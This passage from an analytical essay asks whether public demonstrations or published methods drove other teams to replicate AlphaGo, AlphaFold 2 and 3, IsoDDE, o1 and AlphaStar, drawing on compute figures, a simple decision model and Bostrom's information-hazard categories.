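OpenFold's main training run took about 50,000 GPU-hours, or 5.7 GPU-years. ELF OpenGo had used about 74 GPU-years, on older chips. OpenFold reached about 90% of its final accuracy in the first 1,500 GPU-hours, which would take eight GPUs about eight days.

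It also needed little data to come close to its full accuracy. Ahdritz and colleagues measured accuracy with lDDT, a score from 0 to 1 that compares the distances between nearby atoms in the predicted and true structures. After a short training run on 10,000 protein chains, less than 8% of the full set, the network scored above 0.81. With all the data and a longer run, it peaked at 0.83. With 1,000 chains, it reached 0.64. The first AlphaFold, trained on more than 100,000 chains, had a median score of 0.62 at CASP13, although the test proteins were different.

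These results suggest that the design accounts for much of AlphaFold 2's accuracy, and that a university laboratory could have trained a good version of it in 2021 if it had known the design. They do not show that such a laboratory could have matched AlphaFold 2 with little computing. The last few per cent of accuracy took most of the computing, and the briefly trained versions had not learned some of the rarer structural features.

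### Did RoseTTAFold prompt the release?

Three days after Baek's preprint appeared in June 2021, Hassabis promised broad access to AlphaFold 2, and a month later the RoseTTAFold and AlphaFold 2 papers came out on the same day. In the first version of his post, Outeiral suggested that a university laboratory had forced DeepMind to share its work, which was a natural suspicion given the timing.

He then corrected it after a source, whom he calls reputable but does not name, told him that DeepMind had already promised open code in the manuscript it submitted on 11 May. AlQuraishi, who had reviewed DeepMind's papers, found it "humorous" that people saw the release as a response to RoseTTAFold. He writes that DeepMind made its plan to open the code well before the RoseTTAFold preprint. The published paper gives 11 May as the date *Nature* received the manuscript, about five weeks before the preprint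 and four days before RoseTTAFold entered CAMEO.

AlQuraishi was in a position to know, and he had publicly criticised DeepMind's secrecy in December, so he had no obvious reason to flatter the company. Outeiral's source adds less evidence, because that person may have been AlQuraishi himself or someone at DeepMind. Still, the preprint is very unlikely to have caused the decision to release the code. DeepMind might have heard about Baek's work privately before May, or expected that someone would eventually rebuild the system, but there is no direct evidence of either.

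RoseTTAFold may have had more influence on the timing. Hassabis had a reason to speak up once another laboratory was offering an alternative, and the interval of only three days suggests that he was responding to it. *Nature* accepted DeepMind's paper on 12 July and put it online three days later, six weeks before the printed issue. The journal may have hurried to avoid publishing after the RoseTTAFold paper in *Science*, but it might well have hurried anyway with a result this important. DeepMind had already decided to make the release, and RoseTTAFold probably brought it forward by a few weeks at most.

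## What the demonstrations added to what other teams already knew

A team that already expects a result learns little from seeing it happen. How much other teams learned from AlphaGo's win and AlphaFold 2's score therefore depends on how close they already were and whether they thought the goal was achievable.

### How close other Go programmers were

In December 2014, thirteen months before DeepMind announced AlphaGo, two groups independently reported that a neural network could play respectable Go without looking ahead. Both groups trained networks to predict the next move in games between strong players, then had them play the move they predicted was most likely.

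The network in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014) predicted 41% of moves correctly on one collection of games and 44% on another. It consistently beat GNU Go, a well-known program that does not use Monte Carlo tree search. Bigger networks almost always did better, and the main limit was computing time, so Clark and Storkey expected further gains from scale alone.

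*Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) described a bigger network, with 12 layers. It predicted 55% of moves and won 97% of its games against GNU Go, while a three-layer version won 3%. When the researchers added a tree search, the combination beat the network alone in 87% of games. They predicted that combining networks and search would lead to considerably stronger programs. Two of the four researchers, Aja Huang and David Silver, were later the lead authors of the first AlphaGo paper. DeepMind had therefore published AlphaGo's starting point and intended direction more than a year before the demonstration.

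Tian and Zhu (2015) took the same direction at Facebook. In *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, they trained a network called Darkforest to predict the next three moves instead of one. This hardly improved its accuracy but made it a much better player. Without any search, it won 73% of its games against the open-source program Pachi at a strong setting, compared with 11% for the network of Maddison and colleagues. Training took about two weeks on four graphics chips in a single machine.

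Darkforest judged the whole board well but played local fights badly, while search programs had the opposite strengths and weaknesses. MIT Technology Review's *How Facebook's AI Researchers Built a Game-Changing Go Engine* called combining the two "an obvious way forward", and Tian and Zhu combined them. By January 2016 the resulting program had reached 5 dan on the KGS server, about level with the best commercial programs, and had come third in a KGS tournament. The British Go Association's *Mark Zuckerberg (of Facebook natch) posts about Go* reproduces a post in which Zuckerberg wrote that Facebook was "getting close". According to The Next Web's *Google trumps Facebook in building AI that can win at Go* (2016), he posted it the day before Google presented AlphaGo.

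Zen was improving too. *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, an essay Brundage posted the day before the Lee Sedol match, reports that an experimental version of Zen with neural networks briefly reached 7 dan on KGS that January. Brundage also attributes much of AlphaGo's lead to hardware. DeepMind's largest version ran on 280 graphics chips and 1,920 processors. He estimates that on one graphics chip, AlphaGo would have been only slightly stronger than Zen and Crazy Stone, and perhaps no stronger than the newest Zen.

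Besides the hardware, Facebook lacked a value network, which was worth almost 500 Elo points to AlphaGo. Tian and Zhu did have an idea of how to get one. They suggested training one model to choose moves and another to judge positions, and correcting the move-choosing network whenever the search preferred a different move. AlphaGo Zero later learned in much the same way. (The version of their paper that contains these suggestions also mentions AlphaGo's win, so they may owe something to DeepMind.)

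### What Go specialists expected

Many people had predicted that a computer would need at least another ten years to beat a champion, according to Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*. In 2014, Rémi Coulom had also guessed ten years, though he said he did not like to make predictions. David Fotland, who had written a Go program, called the leap "completely unexpected and unprecedented".

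Others were less pessimistic. Brundage knew of no careful survey of expert opinion, but he gives several examples. Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of poker, told him in 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away. Game AI specialists at a gathering around that time generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or someone else could speed up progress. And in 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in playing strength and projected that programs would overtake humans in about four years. Progress then slowed, so he would probably have given a later date if he had repeated the projection in 2014.

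Some people outside DeepMind had heard that something was coming. Two months before AlphaGo was announced, Kierulf (2015) wrote in *Go at Facebook* that Demis Hassabis had hinted at a surprise from DeepMind.

None of these specialists seems to have thought a superhuman Go program was impossible, but they disagreed about how much time and effort it would take. They learned from AlphaGo's win that existing methods were enough if someone spent enough on them, which is less surprising than learning that such a program was possible at all.

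### What protein groups already had

Structure predictors mainly use pairs of positions that change together, a clue that was known long before it worked well. *Protein Structure Prediction until CASP15* (Elofsson, 2022) traces it to the 1990s, when predictions based on it were only slightly better than random. One problem was that if residue A touches B and B touches C, A and C may change together without touching. In 1999 researchers published a way to separate direct from indirect contacts, but the field largely ignored it. Others rediscovered the idea about ten years later, when more protein families had enough known members for it to be useful.

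Jinbo Xu's group then trained a very deep network to predict which residues touch. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi calls the group's 2016 paper the first real impact of deep learning on the field. The first AlphaFold extended this approach with a deeper network that predicted distances as well as contacts.

Other groups had also tried several of the ideas that later made AlphaFold 2 look new. Claudio Mirabello and Björn Wallner had fed raw alignments into a network in 2019. AlQuraishi's program, RGN, and John Ingraham's NEMO had both predicted structure from sequence end to end. RGN produced a structure in one pass, within milliseconds, and could not refine it. NEMO refined its structures in about 200 steps that imitated physics. AlphaFold 2 uses eight steps, which are not meant to imitate physical folding.

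Neither program could compete with the standard methods. AlQuraishi blames their reliance on single sequences or limited evolutionary information. Elofsson blames the way early end-to-end programs represented a structure. Both may be right, but a researcher in 2019 could not have known which fault to fix first, or whether fixing it would be enough.

The best evidence that others were converging on the same ideas is Facebook's MSA Transformer. Facebook trained it to fill in hidden amino acids in an alignment, much as DeepMind did with AlphaFold 2. AlQuraishi writes in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* that each of the seven innovations listed in DeepMind's paper amounts to a whole paper, and that Facebook had already published one of them. Facebook published it after the AlphaFold 2 talk, but he thinks the two teams worked at the same time. He also believes the geometric attention in AlphaFold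 2 drew on earlier work by Ingraham.

So several groups could have built the parts of AlphaFold 2, but nobody outside DeepMind had come close to building the full system. In 2018 AlQuraishi expected the typical error to fall to 4 ångströms by 2022. In 2020 he observed that this looked about right for the best group after DeepMind. AlphaFold 2 had already reached 1.6 ångströms.

### How far ahead DeepMind was

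Soon after CASP14, AlQuraishi told a friend that academic researchers would have needed ten years to do what DeepMind had done, but the friend thought two. AlQuraishi then wondered if he had been too harsh, but after reading the full method in 2021 he settled on at least five or six years.

These are guesses, and the first change came from a friend's opinion rather than new facts. But the final figure is consistent with his older forecast that most predictions would not score above 90 until the late 2020s, and he knew the competing work very well. He thought part of the lead came from organisation. DeepMind had experienced staff who all worked on the same goal (18 people share first authorship of the AlphaFold 2 abstract), while university laboratories depend on students and postdocs who soon leave and need papers of their own. A rival could learn DeepMind's ideas from a talk, but could not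 acquire such a team that way.

Brundage thought that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of the trend in Go, and that the trend came from small teams with little hardware.

RoseTTAFold came out about seven months after the AlphaFold 2 talk, whereas AlQuraishi estimated that academics would have needed five or six years to match AlphaFold 2. The demonstration alone does not explain that difference of around five years. Baek's team started from DeepMind's main ideas, so any time they saved came from those ideas as well as from knowing that the goal was possible. RoseTTAFold was also less accurate than AlphaFold 2, so it did not meet the standard in AlQuraishi's estimate.

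To measure how fast academics were moving by themselves, AlQuraishi would compare the Baker laboratory's trRosetta at CASP14 with the laboratory's older methods at CASP13, rather than with its later system, RoseTTAFold. The comparison with CASP13 shows two years of progress without any help from AlphaFold 2. Even so, it overstates what academics achieved by themselves, because much of the gain came from the first AlphaFold.

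### When a bare result changes a decision

Even when a result reveals nothing about the method, it can change whether a team tries. AlQuraishi's remark that a solution was now known to be possible is about exactly this. A simple model shows when it matters. Suppose a team starts a project if

f × q × V > C

where f is the chance that the goal is feasible, q is the team's chance of succeeding if it is, V is the value of success and C is the cost of trying. The numbers below are made up, with V and C in the same arbitrary units.

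| Situation | f | q | V | C | f × q × V | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the demonstration | 0.2 | 0.3 | 50 | 5 | 3 | Stay out |
| After a bare result | 1 | 0.3 | 50 | 5 | 15 | Start |
| After a bare result, if being second is worth much less | 1 | 0.3 | 10 | 5 | 3 | Stay out |
| After an outline, still second | 1 | 0.6 | 10 | 3 | 6 | Start |

Announcing a result without the method raises f to 1, which is enough to make the team attempt a replication. But if most of the value lay in being first, the announcement also lowers V, and the team doesn't try. An outline of the method raises q, because the team knows what to try, and lowers C, because it wastes less time on what doesn't work.

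With these numbers, the team would have started without any demonstration if it had put f above one third. At f = 0.5, the left side is already 7.5. A bare result therefore has the most effect on sceptics and people who had never considered the problem, and little effect on a team that was confident from the start. Being second keeps the team out only if it cuts V by about two thirds, to below about 17.

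A demonstration can also keep a team going after it has started. Suppose a team that gives the goal a 20% chance of being feasible makes three independent attempts, each with a 30% chance of success if it is. If all three fail, the team should lower its estimate to

f = (0.2 × 0.7³) / (0.2 × 0.7³ + 0.8) ≈ 0.08

Most teams would give up around then. But a team that has seen someone else succeed has no reason to lower f, and can attribute its failures to its own design.

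The model's assumption that a result proves the goal feasible for everyone is generous, because the result only proves it feasible for a team with DeepMind's resources. If AlphaFold 2 had needed enormous physical simulations, a university laboratory could have fully accepted the result and still had almost no chance of replicating it.

### What the teams said about their reasons

Facebook's history fits the model best, because the company worked on Go both before and after the demonstration. According to American Go E-Journal's *Google and Facebook Race to Solve Go* (2015), Yuandong Tian was drawn to the problem because it was so hard, and Facebook hoped that solving it would improve its other AI and prove the value of the technology. Facebook's f was clearly high enough before AlphaGo won. But the first team to solve a famous problem gets most of the credit, so AlphaGo's win must have lowered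 V. Brundage mentions that the strongest version of Darkforest was offline by March 2016, though a program can go offline for many reasons. When Facebook returned with ELF OpenGo two years later, Tian emphasised that DeepMind had released neither code nor a trained model. An open version could still be the first of its kind, and the AlphaGo Zero paper had meanwhile raised q.

On the day the AlphaGo paper appeared, Tencent's vice-president sent a message asking whether Liu was confident that he could build a Go program. Liu didn't know, so he spent a few weeks on a demo. The demo took few resources, and Tencent learned more from it about its chances than it could have from any announcement by DeepMind. AlphaGo's result alone may have prompted the vice-president's question, but the published method helped Liu answer it.

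Yoji Ojima had spent years on the Go program Zen and already knew that programs could keep improving. His main problem was that he could not pay for the servers. Dwango could, and it announced its support for the project, DeepZenGo, five weeks after AlphaGo's win became public. If the win mattered to DeepZenGo, it was probably because it persuaded Dwango to sponsor the project.

Leela Zero's developers also struggled with the cost of computing. They divided it among volunteers who donated computing time, as *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) describes. Each volunteer covered a small share, and for many the reward may have been taking part.

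Baker's laboratory and AlQuraishi saw the same talk and drew opposite conclusions. AlQuraishi thought V had collapsed. He compared a second solution to a second proof of a theorem, which may be interesting but gets far less attention, and he expected academics to find a second solution hard to publish. Baker's group wanted accurate structures for designing proteins, and a program that came second would supply them just as well. The group also had trRosetta, which lowered C. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi writes that people who enjoy puzzles for their own sake can carry on as before, and that people who enjoy a race might welcome DeepMind as the biggest possible rival. He advises only those who mainly want to improve the world to look elsewhere.

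DeepMind made AlphaFold 2 harder to copy by keeping its method private, but a copy was also more valuable because DeepMind had not released the program. If Baker's group had been able to download AlphaFold 2 in December 2020, it would have had much less reason to build RoseTTAFold.

### Bostrom's distinctions

Two papers by the philosopher Nick Bostrom help distinguish these effects. *Information Hazards* (2011) is about harm that can come from spreading true information, but three of its categories also describe how knowledge spreads in harmless cases, such as Go programs.

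A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a dangerous virus or the blueprint of a bomb. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, which may be all that a capable developer needs. Bostrom includes cases where just showing that something is possible, such as a nuclear bomb, makes others more likely to try to copy it. An *attention hazard* comes from drawing attention to ideas or data that were already public.

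DeepMind's detailed papers and its code correspond to data, and the AlphaFold 2 talk to an idea. AlphaGo Master's 60–0 run would also count as an idea under Bostrom's definition, because it showed that something was possible. A bare result and an outline therefore fall into the same category, although for a team that wants to replicate the work, the result raises f and the outline raises q.

Tencent's behaviour is easier to explain if AlphaGo drew the company's attention to Go than if it showed the company that a strong Go program was possible. A company that has never thought about building a Go program has no estimate of f to revise. Tencent's vice-president may have noticed on 28 January 2016 that Go had become interesting to work on.

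*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) distinguishes between openness about a system's capabilities, the science behind it, and its source code. From January to October 2017, DeepMind was open about AlphaGo Master's ability but not about the science. It published the science but no code for AlphaGo Zero, and eventually published both for AlphaFold 2. Bostrom argued that openness about science and code could intensify competition between developers of advanced AI, and that openness about capabilities possibly could too. His greater caution about capabilities was reasonable, because news of a rival's success can bring some teams into a race and persuade others to leave it.

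### The case for a demonstration effect

When AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, researchers had known for about a year that neural networks could predict good moves and worked well with tree search. Tencent had the money to act on this but did nothing, Facebook had only one or two people working on Go, and Zen was a personal project. Yao wrote to Liu almost as soon as AlphaGo's win became public. Within a few months of the win, Tencent had approved an official project, which grew to thirteen people, and Dwango had hired specialists and bought hardware for Zen. If the game AI specialists were right that a concerted effort would speed things up, then other teams had mainly lacked a reason to make one, which AlphaGo's win gave them.

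The protein field had more ideas than anyone could pursue and no good way to tell which would work. For ten years, researchers ignored a correct method for separating direct from indirect contacts, although they also lacked data. RGN and NEMO had both tried end-to-end prediction and done worse than older methods, so a cautious group might have concluded that the approach would not work. AlphaFold 2's score showed that end-to-end prediction was worth more work.

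AlphaFold 2's result at CASP14 may also have kept Baek's team going. They tried many ways of connecting the alignment to the pair table, and most did not make it into the final design. Before CASP14, a series of disappointing networks would have suggested that the whole approach was wrong, but in 2021 the team knew that some network of this kind had scored above 92. Similarly, when Minigo stopped improving, its developers kept looking for the fault. They knew it was theirs because ELF and Leela Zero had used the same published approach and were stronger.

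### The case for published methods and convergence

However, every successful replication came after DeepMind had disclosed something about how its system worked. The table shows what information other teams had in each period.

| Period | What teams could learn from DeepMind | What they built |
|---|---|---|
| December 2014 to January 2016 | Move-predicting networks with tree search, but no win over a professional | Darkforest and an experimental Zen, both strong amateurs |
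| From January 2016 | AlphaGo's result and method | Fine Art and DeepZenGo, at about professional level within a year |
| January to October 2017 | AlphaGo Master's result, but only the older method | No program known to have matched Master |
| From October 2017 | AlphaGo Zero's result and method | Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and Minigo |
| December 2020 to July 2021 | AlphaFold 2's result and an outline | RoseTTAFold, clearly less accurate than AlphaFold 2 |
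| From July 2021 | AlphaFold 2's result, method and code | OpenFold, about as accurate as AlphaFold 2 |

AlphaGo Master is the nearest thing to a test of how much a result helps other teams without the method, because its strength was public for nine and a half months before its method was. Fine Art kept improving in that time, but there is no good evidence that it caught up. When DeepMind published the AlphaGo Zero method, Pascutto released Leela Zero's code within a week. Nine and a half months is a short time, and a team that knew only the result might have caught up eventually. Still, publishing the method had a visible effect at once, and it is hard to find one from the result alone.

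The finished programs show the same influence. Wu points out that ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero followed the paper so closely that each could run the other's networks. *Learning to Play* (2026) lists both as reimplementations of DeepMind's design, along with Tencent's PhoenixGo. Tencent based PhoenixGo on DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero paper even though it already had Fine Art, one of the strongest programs in the world. Leela Chess Zero came close to AlphaZero's published chess result before the full paper appeared, but its developers had the preprint.

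Other teams would have built some of these programs even without a demonstration, because they were converging on the same methods. Facebook's and Zen's developers were already combining networks with search in 2015 and were gaining ranks quickly. Tian and Zhu may also have thought of training a second network to judge positions. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* counts expert iteration, in which a network learns from the results of its own searches, among the improvements that led to AlphaGo Zero. Other researchers had published that technique some months before DeepMind's paper. If AlphaGo had never existed, a professional would probably have lost to another program by about 2020, as Bowling expected.

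The case that other teams drew on DeepMind's ideas, rather than arriving at similar ones independently, is stronger for proteins. Elofsson writes that the public description of AlphaFold "strongly inspired" RoseTTAFold, and Baker and Baek say much the same. Elofsson calls DeepMind's presentation at CASP14 detailed, whereas AlQuraishi complained that it had almost no detail. AlQuraishi's complaint seems closer to the truth, because there was much he could not work out in December 2020, while Elofsson was writing two years later, long after the full paper was available. But the talk contained enough for Baek's team to build a two-track network that clearly beat trRosetta.

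### How much credit each deserves

Tencent probably needed both the result and the method, which came out together, to build Fine Art. The result gave Tencent a reason to start in January 2016. Liu did not yet know how Go programs worked, and without the method he could hardly have had a demo ready within weeks and a program that beat professionals by August. DeepZenGo needed the demonstration less, since its developer had already begun to use neural networks, but it may have helped the project get funded.

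By the time of Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, the demonstrations had already had most of their effect. Go programmers had known since early 2016 that a program could beat top professionals, and AlphaGo Master had removed any remaining doubt. AlphaGo Zero also showed that a program could reach this level without human games, which probably encouraged volunteers to persist through months of self-play that began with random moves. But they also had a paper describing the method, and most of their later trouble came from details it left out.

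RoseTTAFold is the hardest case because DeepMind presented the outline one day after AlphaFold 2's score became public. Timing can't separate their effects, so the argument has to rest on what each could have done alone. If DeepMind had released only the outline, other groups would have seen a list of ideas that they had mostly tried without much success, and Baker's laboratory might not have dropped its other work to combine them. With only the score, the laboratory would have had a good reason to try but very little idea of what to change. Some groups might even have assumed that such accuracy required physical simulation, and spent years on a method that AlphaFold 2 did not use.

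## Later demonstrations and the risk of choosing only copied cases

People cite AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 partly because other teams caught up with them quickly. The two episodes can therefore show how a team copies a result, but not how often that happens. A list of copied demonstrations would look the same whether one in ten demonstrations was copied or nine in ten were.

Failed attempts are also hard to find, because a team that gives up seldom writes a paper about it. And the date of the first match is the date of the fastest team. Suppose 20 teams try to match a result, and each independently has a 10% chance of managing it within a year. The chance that at least one succeeds is

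1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

An outsider would probably see a match within the year, although most of the teams would fail.

A fair test would start from a list of demonstrations that someone compiled before checking whether other teams had matched them. The cases below are also hand-picked, but they include some that other teams were slow to match or have not matched, and their developers varied widely in how much they disclosed.

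### AlphaFold 3

Abramson, Adler and colleagues presented AlphaFold 3 on 8 May 2024 in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*. Unlike AlphaFold 2, the model predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. A large network first builds a table of relations between pairs of components, much as AlphaFold 2 did. A diffusion module then starts from random atomic positions and removes the noise step by step until it has a structure.

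DeepMind published AlphaFold 3's method in detail, with pseudocode in the supplement, but offered a web server instead of the code or weights. According to Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, scientists could not use the server to predict how proteins would behave in the presence of potential drugs. DeepMind had a commercial reason for this, since its sister company Isomorphic Labs was using AlphaFold 3 to discover drugs.

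Many researchers were angry. Roland Dunbrack, who had reviewed the paper for *Nature*, had repeatedly asked for the code without getting it (Retraction Watch, *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*, 2024). He and nine others wrote to the journal that the disclosure was "appropriate for an announcement on a company website". By 28 May the letter had more than 1,000 signatures, according to Undark. DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli quickly promised to make the model available for academic use within six months, and DeepMind released the code on 11 November 2024. The licence covered only non-commercial use, and researchers had to apply for the weights (Goddard, *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, 2024). DeepMind had already planned to release AlphaFold 2's code before RoseTTAFold appeared, but the protest seems to have changed its mind about releasing AlphaFold 3's.

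The Chinese company Baidu published a technical report on HelixFold3, its version of AlphaFold 3, at the end of August 2024, and the American start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September. Both reported accuracy close to AlphaFold 3's, about four months after the paper and two months before DeepMind released its code. Boltz-1, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, followed within days of the code release, too soon to have drawn much on it. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, described its version, Protenix, in January 2025.

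These early claims rested on the developers' own tests. AlQuraishi's group and its partners were more cautious and took longer, releasing a preview of OpenFold3 in October 2025, 17 months after the AlphaFold 3 paper. OpenFold's list of remaining work still included "full parity on all modalities" with AlphaFold 3, meaning equal accuracy for every kind of molecule. In March 2026 the OpenFold Consortium reported "competitive performance" and began to publish its training data.

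*Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (Jang, Kim and Ahn, September 2026) compared AlphaFold 3 with three open models built by other teams. Most of the tests came from FoldBench, a public collection of complexes. The table gives the percentage of successful predictions for each model when it made 25 predictions per test and only the one with the highest confidence score counted.

| Type of complex | AlphaFold 3 | Protenix (2026 version) | ESMFold2 | OpenDDE |
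|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two proteins | 74.1 | 74.5 | 75.9 | 74.1 |
| Antibody and its target | 52.4 | 47.6 | 52.4 | 59.4 |
| Protein and small molecule | 61.2 | 62.7 | 64.3 | 55.3 |
| Protein and small molecule, unlike the training data | 28.9 | 21.1 | 27.8 | – |

The antibody row covers only 170 complexes, so each score in it has a standard error of nearly four points, and Protenix's deficit there could be due to chance. On ordinary complexes, at least one open model matches or beats AlphaFold 3 in every row. AlphaFold 3 kept a small lead on large assemblies of several proteins, but that test had only 18 examples.

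Jang and colleagues wanted to show that their way of combining the models beats each one alone, so they had some incentive to leave the single models weak, but no obvious reason to favour one over another. So outsiders had roughly matched AlphaFold 3 by 2026, but it is much less certain that they had done so by September 2024.

### Isomorphic Labs' drug design engine

On 10 February 2026, Isomorphic Labs announced IsoDDE, a drug design engine that it does not plan to share. Isomorphic Labs' *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE* (2026) gives many test results over 27 pages but very little detail about the method. According to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, AlQuraishi called IsoDDE an advance on the scale of an AlphaFold 4 and added that "we know nothing of the details".

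The company's president, Max Jaderberg, would say only that the models were "profoundly different" from other efforts and that the gains came from a combination of computing, data and algorithms. He kept the method private but hoped the report would "galvanize" other teams by showing that such gains were possible.

Clinical Laboratory International's *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine* lists the main scores. The next table compares them with those of the best open model in Jang and colleagues' tests. The last row comes from Runs N' Poses, a benchmark that tests whether a model can handle proteins and small molecules unlike those in its training data.

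| Test | IsoDDE | AlphaFold 3, as Isomorphic ran it | Best single open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibody and its target | 75.6% | 47.9% | 59.4% (OpenDDE) |
| Protein and small molecule | 76.0% | 64.9% | 64.3% (ESMFold2) |
| Protein and small molecule, least like the training data | 50% | 23.3% | 27.8% (ESMFold2) |

The two sets of tests are not strictly comparable. AlphaFold 3's scores differ by four to six points between them, in both directions, and the examples in the last row may not be identical. But differences of four to six points are too small to explain IsoDDE's lead of 12 to 22 points over the open models.

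IsoDDE also predicts how strongly a drug will bind to its target. On one standard set of examples, its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured strengths, compared with 0.78 for the leading physics-based method. Unlike IsoDDE, that method needs an experimental structure to start from.

The most direct answer came in July 2026, when Hua, Ma and colleagues released OpenDDE with its code and weights and claimed "IsoDDE-level" accuracy in *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine*. Even the name looks like a response to Isomorphic. They trained it on 400 GPUs for six weeks and 64 newer ones for a seventh, a total of about 414,000 GPU-hours, or 47 GPU-years, which is eight times as much as OpenFold's main run.

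Their own results do not quite support the claim. They report a score of 70.0% on the FoldBench antibody complexes, nearly six points below IsoDDE's, and they mention a remaining gap when discussing the effect of more training. Jang and colleagues measured only 59.4% for the same model. Part of that difference may come from the number of attempts, since these programs do better when there are more predictions to select from. IsoDDE's share of high-quality predictions on a set of new antibody complexes rose from 39% to 59% when Isomorphic gave it 1,000 random starts per target.

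Small molecules are a bigger problem for OpenDDE. AlQuraishi was especially impressed by IsoDDE's accuracy on drugs that differ greatly from its training data. Hua and colleagues don't claim that OpenDDE performs well on small molecules, and in the outside test it did worse than AlphaFold 3.

Deep Origin (2026), another drug discovery company, responded the day after the announcement by congratulating Isomorphic on catching up. It said it had presented equally good results on Runs N' Poses at a conference in August 2025. If so, it achieved them without help from the demonstration. But the company was promoting its own product, and no independent test supports its claim.

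By early October 2026, almost eight months after the announcement, no outside team had a credible match for IsoDDE as a whole. This may be weak evidence about the effect of secrecy, because Isomorphic might have data that others cannot get. Diego del Alamo of Takeda Pharmaceuticals noted that Isomorphic had tried hard to get access to drug companies' private structures. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, doubted that private data had been essential, given how much his own team was still getting out of public data. He called IsoDDE "a new baseline to match — but also to pass". If he is right, a match may just need more time. The open teams took longer than eight months to match AlphaFold 3 in outside tests, even with a detailed paper to work from.

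### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI announced its language model o1 on 12 September 2024 in *Learning to Reason with LLMs*. Before it answers, o1 works through the problem in a long text called a chain of thought. OpenAI reported that o1, on a single try, solved 74% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American school students. Its earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%.

OpenAI said that it had trained o1 by reinforcement learning, which means rewarding a model for good outputs, and that accuracy rose steadily both with more of this training and with more time to think. It published a few complete chains of thought but hid the others from users, citing competition as one reason. It did not disclose the training procedure, the rewards or the data, so other teams had only an outline, less detailed than the AlphaFold 2 talk.

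On 20 January 2025, a little over four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, with its weights and a paper on how it had trained the model. DeepSeek began with an experiment called R1-Zero. It took an ordinary language model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and gave it problems whose answers a program could check. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem. A correct answer earned a reward, as did putting the reasoning in the required format. DeepSeek then compared each answer's reward r with the rest of its group:

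advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the text of the correct answers more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely, without anyone showing the model how to reason. During training, its answers grew longer and its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

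R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek therefore trained the model on a few thousand readable examples before applying reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 worked solutions, added 200,000 examples of other tasks, and trained the original model on all of them. A last round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

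| Test | R1 | o1, December 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing software | 49.2% | 48.9% |

DeepSeek ran the tests on R1 itself and took o1's scores from OpenAI. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a half-point difference on it means nothing, but o1 was probably somewhat better at science. Overall, R1 closely matched o1. On the same day another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, reported similar mathematics scores for its model Kimi k1.5, which suggests that several teams were capable of making the approach work.

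DeepSeek also listed methods that had failed, including Monte Carlo tree search, which it had tried because of AlphaGo and AlphaZero. Many outsiders had guessed that o1 relied on something similar. OpenAI's demonstration showed that a model could learn to reason much better, but not which methods to avoid, so DeepSeek had to find that out for itself.

At the end of January 2025, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of DeepSeek training on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a practice called distillation. If that is true, R1 is a weaker case of replication, because a team that trains on another model's answers gets part of what the original developer paid to create, even without the code or weights. The four-month gap would then measure how fast DeepSeek could build on OpenAI's product as well as how fast it could rebuild it.

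When *Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek denied that it had deliberately distilled OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web pages in the base model's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. It also said it had collected this data by July 2024, before o1 existed.

The most useful evidence is the rise from 15.6% to 71.0%. If DeepSeek described R1-Zero accurately, the model made that gain without any teacher's examples, so distillation can't directly account for it. The base model could still have learned from OpenAI's earlier models, which may have made the reinforcement learning easier. R1's later stages used written examples, so distillation is harder to rule out there. Distillation may have helped DeepSeek, but it probably wasn't the source of the main idea.

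### AlphaStar

A detailed paper does not guarantee that other teams will match the result quickly either. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, beat two professional players 10–0 in games that DeepMind showed in January 2019, then lost a live game to one of them. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals and colleagues, 2019), published on 30 October, reported that AlphaStar had ranked above 99.8% of human players on the public server with each of the game's three races, which have different units and need different strategies.

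The paper came with pseudocode and game records, but not the complete code or trained weights. DeepMind had trained a league of programs against one another for 44 days, using 32 TPUs for each program in training.

Two Chinese teams reported strong programs about a year later. Tencent's TStarBot-X could compete with expert players using far less computing power, but it played only one race. SCC, from the start-up inspir.ai, beat professionals at a live event. Neither program, nor any later one, is known to have repeated AlphaStar's test on the public server with all three races.

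Nobody has shown that such a match is impossible, and its absence is probably due to a lack of interest. Most of the credit had already gone to AlphaStar, and a second program would have been expensive to train and of little commercial use.

### GPT-3 and Cottier's attempt to separate the causes

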